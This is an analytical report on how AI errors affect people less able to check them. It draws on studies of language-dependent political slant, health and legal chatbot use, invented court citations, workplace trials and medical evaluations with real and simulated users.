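The researchers could not retrain a commercial model, so they compared its answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language and without labels showing the original language. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On other questions they chose it about half the time, as they would have by guessing.

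The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government, relative to their answers in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated the comparison with current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this difference in favourability.

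That correlation is very strong, but it does not prove that state media caused the difference. People in a country without a free press may praise the government online out of fear or conviction, and a model would learn from that too. A more favourable answer is also not necessarily false. The retraining experiment makes the influence of state media more plausible, but outsiders do not know what text the commercial models were trained on.

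Checking one source against another also catches fewer errors when both rely on the same material. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions about politics and looks up each answer in a newspaper. The chatbot and the newspaper each get 10 wrong. In the first column of the table, their mistakes are independent. In the second, they share 8 because both rely on the same official text.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
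|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 88 |
| Only the chatbot wrong | 9 | 2 |
| Only the newspaper wrong | 9 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

If the newspaper's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's, it contradicts 9 of the chatbot's 10 wrong answers, and an answer on which the two agree is wrong only about once in 80 times. If they share most of their mistakes, the newspaper contradicts only 2, and checking lowers the risk only from 10% to 8.3%. The sources also agree more often (96 times instead of 82), so the woman may come to trust both more. A second newspaper may not help either, since the Chinese government's scripts ran in commercial papers as well as party ones.

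Web search can bring the same text back into a chatbot's answer. Forum AI found that the four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. Some of these citations may be harmless, because it is reasonable to cite Chinese state media when explaining the Chinese government's position.

The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media sites supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in a large collection of web text. The paper counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and these supply nearly all of the 7% share in Hausa. In Belarusian, about 60% of the state media pages come from outlets under editorial control.

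But counting by website may miss most of the influence. Li and colleagues estimated that state media made up only 0.2% of Chinese web text. Waight and colleagues compared wording instead and found matches in 1.64% of documents, about eight times as much. Only 12% of those matches came from known government and news sites, so counting by website would have given them about 0.2% too. The two teams used different collections and definitions, so the close agreement is partly luck. Even so, official text in Belarusian may well have spread beyond official sites too.

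Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o and three other older models read state media before saying which country various disputed territories belong to. When the models read only one country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. When they read articles from all the countries involved, their answers in different languages agreed with each other more but with Wikipedia less, so they were no more accurate, at least if Wikipedia is right.

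Some developers try to remove this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, explains that Russian web text on certain topics mostly reflects the state's view because the law suppresses other views, so the model's developers filter Russian text more heavily. Meanwhile, many independent publishers have blocked the programs that collect web pages. Largely for this reason, outlets under state editorial control came to supply 93% of the English state media pages collected in 2025, although state media of all kinds made up only about 0.2% of English text.

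People who read a second language can partly check a model by asking it the same question in both languages. Someone who asks about a minister in Turkish and English may notice that the answers differ, but a person who reads only Turkish cannot make this comparison. A model can also be slanted in both languages. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in English as well as in Chinese.

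A slanted chatbot may still be better than a censored press. Before its extra training, Llama 2 called China an autocracy in Chinese, which a reader would be unlikely to find in a party newspaper. None of these experiments measured what readers came to believe, so it is unknown whether chatbots leave people in countries without a free press with more false beliefs or fewer.

### People without a doctor to ask

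For health questions, the most useful second source is usually a professional. In early 2026, 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, according to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health research organisation KFF. Texas 2036, a policy group, reports from the same poll that the figure was 40% among people without health insurance and 31% among those with it.

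Uninsured people may use AI more because they can't afford a doctor, but they also tend to be younger, and younger adults use AI more. Age alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since only 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for health information. Differences in income or health might explain more of it. Surveys of the general public also usually include few uninsured people, which makes the 40% estimate imprecise.

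In the same KFF poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a visit, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider. These reasons were more common among young people and those with lower incomes. Most users did not call either one a major reason, and 80% of all adults had sought information from a health professional in the past year.

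Uninsured people are therefore over-represented among users but far from a majority. If one adult in ten is uninsured, the poll's figures imply that uninsured people make up about an eighth of those who ask AI about their health.

Insured people can also lack access to care. PBS interviewed an assistant principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70 hours a week. She uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment. She lacks time, which a survey question about insurance would not measure.

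When someone uses a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor, its advice affects whether a doctor can correct its errors. If it wrongly tells them to go, the doctor will discover the mistake and they will have lost an afternoon, but if it wrongly tells them to stay at home, they won't see the one person likely to notice. Doctors can therefore catch false alarms much more easily than false reassurance. People without a regular doctor also miss the chance to be corrected during a visit for some other reason.

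About 42% of people who used AI for advice on physical health did not then consult a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, which cites KFF's March results. Texas 2036 notes that follow-up was even less common for mental health. KFF found that most people who get health information from AI or social media are confident they can tell what is true, and suggests that this confidence may be why few of them check the information.

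Not following up is often reasonable, since a person with a cold rarely needs a doctor. The 42% who did not follow up include people who received good advice to rest and people who received bad advice. The figure also does not show whether uninsured people followed up less than others, got more wrong answers or suffered more harm. To find out, researchers would need to record what the chatbot told each person, what that person did next and how their health changed. The polls support only the narrower conclusion that people with less access to care use AI for health somewhat more.

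### How blind people check image descriptions

Blind people who use AI to describe photographs, documents or their surroundings cannot check the description by looking, but many have developed other ways to catch errors. In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Rahaf Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they verify the output of these tools. The tools often failed on complicated page layouts, some languages and cultural objects.

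The participants experimented with the tools to learn where they fail, used their other senses, compared results from different devices and chose when to involve a sighted person. For example, if an app describes a tin of soup as peaches, a blind cook can shake the tin, and she may know the sound better than a sighted cook who has never needed to listen for it.

These methods work better for some errors than for others. Shaking a tin will not reveal its expiry date, and touch cannot distinguish two medicines in identical bottles. A second app may repeat the first one's mistake if both run on the same model. A sighted friend is a more independent check, but may not be available, and the user may not want to share a bank statement.

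The interviews show how people check, but not what share of errors they catch, because participants could describe only the mistakes they had noticed. Researchers could measure that share by planting known errors in descriptions of real objects and letting blind people handle the objects and use their usual tools. They might find that an experienced blind user catches more mistakes than a sighted person who glances at the screen and assumes the description is right.

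## Outside the laboratory, who gains from AI and who is harmed by its errors?

In several workplaces, the weakest workers have gained the most from AI, even though one might expect it to hurt them most if people who know less follow more wrong answers. These gains are the best evidence against the claim that AI's errors mainly harm the least able, because the evidence comes from real jobs.

### Customer support agents

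Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied technical support agents whose company gave them an assistant built on a GPT model. Their 2023 working paper covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software product management. Newer and less skilled agents became substantially better at solving customers' problems, while the most skilled and experienced got no significant benefit. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the version published in 2025 also found larger gains for less skilled agents, along with an overall rise in problems solved per hour.

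The assistant seems to have helped by spreading good habits, since its suggestions led weaker agents to write more like strong ones. The best agents had less to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* describes a newer field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, and suggests that AI can even disrupt the work of top performers. Weaker workers often gain the most in other jobs too. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, list studies of writing, consulting and job search that tend to show this pattern, with software development and entrepreneurship as exceptions.

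The worker who gains the most from AI can also follow the most errors. Suppose an assistant is right about 90 problems in 100. A novice who could solve 60 alone accepts every suggestion and gets 90 right. An expert who could solve 88 alone accepts the right suggestions, corrects half the wrong ones and gets 95 right. The novice gains 30 correct answers and the expert 7, but the novice follows 10 wrong suggestions and the expert 5. Similarly, lay people judging moles would have gained on average from any AI that was right more than about 61% of the time.

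The results for support agents are therefore good evidence that weaker workers can be better off with AI, but they are weak evidence about who follows its errors. They are even weaker evidence about who is harmed by those errors, because when an agent passes on a wrong fix, the customer is left with broken software.

### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a trial in which access to AI seems to have harmed the weaker participants. They recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave half of them a WhatsApp contact for GPT-4, prompted to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half received a standard business guide.

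The researchers found no clear effect on average revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were already doing well may have gained just over 15%, while those doing badly did 8% to 10% worse, depending on the version of the paper. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

The average also doesn't show the widening gap between owners. If one earns $300 a month and another $100, a 15% gain for the first and an 8% loss for the second leave them with $345 and $92. Their combined earnings rise by $37, although the poorer owner earns $8 less.

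Each figure comes from only part of the sample, so neither is precise. In an early draft, Otis and colleagues wrote that weak performers did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. In later versions, they reported that neither the two groups' questions nor the advice they received explained the gap, and attributed it to which advice each group chose to act on. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the research team, attributes the gap to the owners' judgment. The trial randomised who got the adviser, not what they did with it, so this explanation is plausible but less certain than the gap itself.

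If the later explanation is right, the trial closely fits the worry that AI errors fall mainly on people who are less able to check them. Both groups received similar advice, and the people with less business skill did worse with it. But the bad advice may not have been false. An adviser might suggest cutting prices, which could help a shop with unsold stock and ruin one with thin margins. It is debatable whether that counts as an AI error, but the owner still has to know enough about the business to see that the suggestion doesn't fit.

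### Why support agents gained and some entrepreneurs lost

Customer support agents see the same problems repeatedly, so an AI can pass on what worked for their colleagues. A hairdresser deciding what to charge has no such record to draw on. She also has to choose among several suggestions that may all sound sensible, whereas an agent only has to judge one reply to one customer.

People also discover some errors sooner than others. When a suggested fix fails, the customer tells the agent within minutes, and the agent learns to distrust that kind of suggestion. Losses from a price cut may take months to show up in the accounts, and by then the owner may blame the weather or a new competitor.

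The trials did not vary these features one at a time, and they also differed in their AI systems, countries and measures of success. But a lay user who asks a chatbot about a lease or an unexplained lump resembles the hairdresser more than the support agent. The question may come up once in a lifetime, the answer depends on details the chatbot does not have, and the result may not be known for years. The Kenyan trial is therefore probably a better guide to how AI affects lay users, even though more studies resemble the one of support agents.

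### People who sue without a lawyer

American courts offer a larger, though less controlled, test of lay users doing open-ended work. For about two decades, people represented themselves in roughly 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. It rose most in cases that mainly require a well-organised account of the facts, such as consumer credit disputes, and hardly at all in patent or securities fraud cases. They can't prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, but they found no comparable rise in 25 years of records.

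AI helps some people get to court. For *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Law360 Pulse interviewed a software engineering manager named Zhong. He and his son used AI to draft and file complaints alleging discrimination against Asian American applicants, and he has had some early success. He calls AI "a game changer" for people who speak English as a second language and have no legal training.

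The typical result has changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements went from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. But the number of cases doubled, so settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. If AI is responsible, it has brought roughly 500 more settlements and 1,300 more dismissals each quarter. People whose cases are dismissed have spent months of effort and, unless the court waived it, a $405 filing fee. Many of those who settled would presumably say the risk was worth taking.

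Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in the complaints themselves, such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse. Complaints with strong signs cited about a third more legal authorities per thousand words than other recent complaints, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%). Among cases that ended in a judgment for one side, plaintiffs who filed them won 6.4%, compared with 8.4% for other plaintiffs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

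AI may have made weak cases look strong, perhaps also to the people filing them. Or it may have led people with weaker claims to file when they otherwise would not have. The result may also partly reflect how AI use was measured. Someone who checks and rewrites a chatbot's text will leave fewer traces of AI than someone who pastes it in, so the comparison may partly be between careful and careless users. The method also flagged some complaints from before ChatGPT existed.

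These plaintiffs are not necessarily poor, either. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, and that complaints with signs of AI were not significantly more likely than others to come with a waiver. Most people who sue without a lawyer lack legal training, but they may have money, education and time.

### Invented cases in court filings

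Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so the database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

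Most of the decisions concern people representing themselves. At the start of June, about 60% of the database's 1,058 American cases involved self-represented people and 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In October the software company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American entries, 587 of them (39%) involving lawyers, so the split has been stable. The labels also seem reliable. Stanford CIS (2025) reviewed 117 American cases listed under lawyers or their staff and found only two that concerned people representing themselves.

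New cases have become less common. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the most recent counts may grow as he finds more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better AI. He told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The database holds roughly 900 American cases involving self-represented people, collected over more than three years, while such people were involved in over 41,000 federal civil cases in 2025 alone.

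### Turning counts into rates

A 60:40 split does not mean that self-represented people make this mistake more often than lawyers. That depends on how many of each there are. If self-represented people account for a share *s* of the cases in the database and a share *q* of everyone who files, their rate relative to lawyers is

*relative rate = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]*

With *s* at 60%, self-represented people and lawyers cite invented cases at the same rate if self-represented people make up 60% of filers. If they make up a smaller share, they cite invented cases more often than lawyers do.

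*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) counts 41,377 civil cases with at least one self-represented party and 205,232 with none, across 89 federal districts in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. That puts the share with a self-represented party at about 17%. The share appears to be much higher when state courts are included. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) estimates that 75% of the 20 million civil cases in American courts each year involve someone without a lawyer.

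| What is counted | Self-represented share (*q*) | Their rate relative to lawyers' |
|---|---|---|
| Each side in a federal case | 8% | 16 times |
| Each federal case | 17% | 7 times |
| Each American civil case | 75% | half |

The first row assumes that each case has two sides and that every self-represented person faces a lawyer. The first two rows both assume that the 60:40 split holds in federal court.

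The last row is the least reliable. Many of the people without lawyers in state courts are defendants in eviction or debt cases who never turn up, and they can't cite a fake case if they file nothing. The right denominator is the number of people who submit legal arguments, but no national count of them seems to be available. In federal court, at least, self-represented people probably file invented citations several times as often as lawyers.

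Part of that difference may be because self-represented people use AI more. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara County, California, 72% of this year's complaints by self-represented people showed signs of AI, compared with about a third of those by lawyers. If the same were true in federal court, the rate per AI-assisted case would be about 3.4 times as high for self-represented people, instead of 7 times. This estimate is rough because Santa Clara is in Silicon Valley and AI is hard to detect in legal writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that a single detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own method on filings that judges had already caught.

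The remaining gap fits the idea that ability to check matters. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes from court rulings that people without a lawyer cannot search commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI invents cases. But lawyers may also use better AI tools, which would lower *e* rather than *f*. The database may also miss some lawyers' mistakes, because an opponent without a lawyer is less likely to notice a fake case.

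The case of Mehlhorn, a litigant in the database, shows how hard checking can be even after a warning. She was appealing against a credit union in Wisconsin, which pointed out that cases in her brief did not exist. Her reply did not address this and cited eight new cases, four of which also appeared to be fictitious. She may have asked the same chatbot again, though the court did not establish how she found them.

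Invented citations are among the easier legal errors to catch, because anyone can search for a case by name. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for this from the non-profit Free Law Project. It is much harder for a lay user to spot that a real case does not support the argument. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of legal writing by AI. As models stop inventing cases, the count in the database could fall to nearly zero while people still lose because of poor arguments.

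### Who pays for an invented citation

Courts have often been lenient with people who represent themselves. Many of the 2024 entries in Charlotin's database end in a warning, and one New York judge cited the special consideration that courts owe such litigants. Of the several hundred self-represented litigants in the database, at least 24 in the United States had received fines or other monetary sanctions by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. The largest was more than $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that invented material is often only one of several reasons for a penalty, and that many of these people are also "vexatious litigants", who sue repeatedly without good grounds.

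Lawyers risk their livelihoods as well as their money. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a recent case in which a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Regulators in Victoria, Australia, stopped another lawyer from running his own practice and placed him under supervision for two years. *L* may well be higher per mistake for lawyers than for most people who represent themselves.

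The penalty is not always the main loss, however. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out an appeal against the city of Long Beach because the lawyer's brief cited two non-existent cases and misdescribed about a dozen others. The clients who lost their appeal had relied on AI indirectly, through their lawyer, much like the patient whose physician hands her a translation that neither of them can check. The 60:40 split is based on who made the mistake, so some of the lawyers' 40% should be counted as harm to people who could not check.

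A man named Karlen, appealing in Missouri without a lawyer, could not check the AI used to write his brief or the person he had hired to write it. He said he had paid an online consultant, supposedly an attorney, to do the work cheaply, and the consultant used AI. At least 22 of the brief's 24 case citations were fabricated. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000.

### Losses that people report

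Few settings other than courts keep a public record of AI mistakes. Registers of AI incidents collect striking cases, but they don't record how many people asked similar questions or how many came to no harm. They also depend on somebody noticing the mistake. The OECD's register includes Google's advice that pancreatic cancer patients avoid fat because experts caught the error. Without them, a patient who followed the advice and lost weight would probably have blamed the cancer.

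In 2025 Pearl.com surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from a chatbot, according to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026). Pearl.com sells access to human experts, so it benefits if people think chatbots are dangerous. With 2,000 respondents, chance alone would move the figure by only about two percentage points, but how Pearl.com chose its respondents and worded its questions could move it far more.

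Some reported losses also involve no error, and some errors cause losses that go unreported. Someone who buys a sensible index fund on a chatbot's advice and sells after a bad month has lost money without receiving a wrong answer. A person whose chatbot overlooked a tax credit may be hundreds of dollars worse off and still sincerely answer no. The true figure could be well above or below 19%. Even an accurate figure would not show whether less knowledgeable people lost more, unless the survey also measured what respondents knew.

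### Errors that nobody reports

People can't report an error they don't recognise. If those least able to check AI output are also the least likely to discover its errors later, complaints and surveys will understate the harm to them.

The effect could be large enough to reverse the apparent pattern. In the example of Ruth and Daniel, 100 people like Ruth would act on 150 wrong answers and 100 people like Daniel on 560. Suppose the Ruths later recognise 60% of their errors, the Daniels recognise 10%, and both groups complain about every error they recognise. The Ruths would send in 90 complaints and the Daniels 56. Anyone who counted complaints would conclude that the Ruths suffer more, even though the Daniels acted on nearly four times as many wrong answers. The Daniels would complain more than the Ruths only if they recognised more than 16% of their errors.

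The Ruths may also report errors they caught in time, which increases the number of complaints but not the harm. People who write well, speak the language and have spare time are also more likely to complain about anything.

These percentages are invented. To estimate the real ones, researchers could ask volunteers to share their chatbot histories, have specialists look for errors, and compare what they find with what the volunteers had noticed. This would be expensive, and the specialists would need to know a lot about each person's circumstances.

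Under-reporting probably matters less for sudden, severe harm. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide did not realise what was wrong with him, but his doctors found out. Slow or invisible losses are more likely to go unrecorded. A business owner in Kenya who followed bad pricing advice might never have connected it with a poor year. Otis and colleagues could detect such losses because they compared owners with and without the AI, rather than relying on anyone to notice a mistake.

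Courts avoid much of the problem in another way. When someone files a document, the opponent has every reason to look for flaws, and a judge reads it too. Mehlhorn's fake cases came to light although she apparently had not spotted them herself. Charlotin's database is therefore a better record of errors by people who cannot check for them than any list of complaints, at least for errors that leave a false citation in the filing.

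This evidence still covers only people who file something in court. Bloomberg Government reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. If the allegation is true, the bad advice came to light because it led her to court. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim, she won't file one, and no opponent or judge will read the chatbot's answer.

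## Do tests of a model on its own predict how ordinary users fare?

A patient who gets bad advice at home often leaves no record of it, so researchers can instead test people on invented cases with known answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this with 1,298 people in Britain. Tested on their own, three chatbots named a relevant illness in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%.

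### Ten medical scenarios

Three doctors wrote ten stories about someone falling ill in everyday life, with problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each story until they agreed on what the patient should do. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

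Participants imagined being the patient in up to two of the stories. They chose one of the five options and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering) or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 answers.

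The table shows how each model did alone, and how often it mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| With a participant: mentions a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Alone: chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition than the people who used chatbots. Its odds were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so at most about 48% of the time. It was also more likely to name the most dangerous conditions.

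The groups did not reliably differ in how well they chose what to do. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. That claim is too strong, because chatbots had no measurable effect on the decision that matters most to a patient's health, and no group in the experiment relied on its own judgment alone.

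Even the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who always copied them would still have been wrong in about 44% of cases. The gap between the models and their users was about 13 percentage points for choosing what to do and more than 60 for naming a condition.

Part of that larger gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and wrong ones were not penalized, so a longer list had a better chance. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the models suggested 2.21 per conversation.

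### How the conversations failed

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they read the whole scenario directly. Accuracy fell by roughly 26 percentage points at this stage, and by at least 34 more between the chatbot's suggestions and the participant's final answer. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario.

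Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. Bean and colleagues reproduce a conversation about gallstones in which the user did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients from only a referral letter and a conversation with the patient.

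The models also misread what users told them. In two conversations they focused on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others they began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. One model gave a participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. Someone in Britain would probably notice the wrong phone number but would find a wrong diagnosis harder to spot.

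When a chatbot suggested several possible conditions, users were bad at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Of the conditions users named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. This is the study's most direct evidence about users' ability to check a chatbot's answers.

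Some users ignored a correct suggestion, though the published figures do not separate them from users who picked the wrong item on a list. One participant seems to have held back information to test whether the model's suggestions fitted it. Two others appeared to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

In the harm formula, leaving out a symptom raises *e*, and choosing a wrong suggestion contributes to *f*. Ignoring a right answer affects neither, so the 60-point gap does not measure how often people follow AI errors.

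Users sometimes corrected the chatbot. In a scenario about kidney stone pain, one participant redirected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms, and the participant reached the right conclusion. But people may not notice when the chatbot needs correcting. Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they had named relevant conditions less often.

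### One headache and two replies

In one story, a 20-year-old engineering student with no long-term illnesses suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding in the space around the brain, and needs emergency care. The doctors' list of relevant conditions also included meningitis.

Two participants who took this story to GPT-4o both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and advised resting in a dark, quiet room. A participant who followed that advice would choose self-care, the least urgent of the five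 options, for a condition that could kill a real patient.

Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the study, told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes in wording had so large an effect. But a doctor would not consider this change subtle, because a headache that starts suddenly is a classic warning sign of bleeding. The second participant left out the sudden onset, probably without realising that it was crucial. GPT-4o still should have done better, because a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and the model could have asked how quickly the pain came on.

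### Why exam questions did not predict the result

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues chose 236 of these questions about the conditions in their stories and compared each model's score with its users' scores on the stories. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching story.

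Some of this mismatch is noise. For example, there were only six questions about tinnitus, so a single answer moved that score by 17 points. But a weak relationship is to be expected, because an exam question skips most of the steps at which the conversations failed. The question writer has already picked out the symptoms that matter and put them in medical language. An exam question about the student at the cinema would almost certainly include the word "sudden". The exam also doesn't test whether a frightened person can find the right answer among three suggestions.

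Longer case histories can have a similar problem if people write them after the diagnosis is known. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the text in such tests with the information on record when the patient arrived. Models made the correct diagnosis about 15 to 20 percentage points more often from the test text, even after the researchers deleted diagnostic terms. With a differently worded prompt, one of these gaps shrank to 10 points. The AI agents kept the same ranking either way, so an exam-style test might still identify the better model while exaggerating how well it would do in a clinic.

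The mismatch also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, to collect 7,336 conversations between people and two models. A model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it, and the two accuracies differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

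### What simulated users lack

To add the conversation that exam questions leave out, a developer could have another model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o each story, telling it that it was a patient without medical knowledge, and having it consult the three chatbots in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

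The simulated patients' results also did not reliably predict which stories real people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one story than on another, GPT-4o's real users did only about 3 points better at choosing what to do, and no better at naming a condition. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten stories, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

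GPT-4o still has its medical knowledge when told it has none, so it presumably recognises that "sudden" matters and keeps the word when it summarises the story. A participant earning £2.25 also has a reason to hurry that GPT-4o lacks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured such differences in customer service. They had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, and compared them with 31 simulated users. For each habit, such as politeness or showing frustration, they calculated

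*match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)*

where *M* is how much the simulated users do it and *H* how much people do. If people show frustration in 20% of conversations and simulated users in 5%, the match is 40. The researchers averaged such scores with measures of how closely the simulated users matched people's success rates and their ratings of the service. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

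The simulated users were too cooperative and gave all their information at once. They rarely seemed unsure, and when the agent made a mistake, they adjusted to it instead of objecting as a person would. This made the agent's job easier, so it succeeded more often than it did with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. The match scores also compare averages, so a simulated user could score well without resembling people who struggle to explain a problem.

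Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users represent some groups worse than others. They chose 18 shopping tasks, such as returning an order, on which simulated customers succeeded 50% of the time on average. Real people then attempted these tasks with GPT-4o as the customer service agent. Americans who spoke standard English succeeded 50.6% of the time, and speakers of African American English 39.4%. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. The simulated average was therefore almost exactly right for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second.

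The close match for speakers of standard English was partly luck, because the simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some easier ones. Some of the underestimation was unavoidable, since the hardest tasks were those that simulated customers had failed five times out of five, and a few of those failures were probably bad luck. Among young adults, success rates did not differ significantly between India (46.2%), Kenya (43.5%) and Nigeria (43.7%).

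Newer simulated patients are more elaborate. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a patient with low health literacy may say "the little white heart pill" instead of naming the drug, and patients reveal their medical history only when asked. But vocabulary is easier to simulate than behavior. *ResidencyRL* notes that real patients, especially those with low health literacy, also overstate or understate their concerns, misjudge how serious a symptom is and resist recommendations.

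*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) includes simulated patients who are disoriented or give vague and incomplete answers. Two senior physicians checked 32 conversations, judging, among other things, whether a real patient could plausibly have said each line. This check is useful, but it can't show whether simulated patients make the same mistakes as often as real ones, because every line could be plausible even if no simulated patient ever ignored good advice.

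Training a simulated user on real conversations can help predict how people fare. When Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their data, the correlation between its predictions and people's accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. But the training conversations must come from the kinds of users whose results it is meant to predict, because a simulation trained on confident English speakers may not learn how other people ask for help.

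### Did less educated participants do worse?

Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English, internet use, medical expertise and experience with chatbots. Their main results do not break down the effect of chatbots by any of these traits, and their supplementary tables test the traits only as possible confounders.

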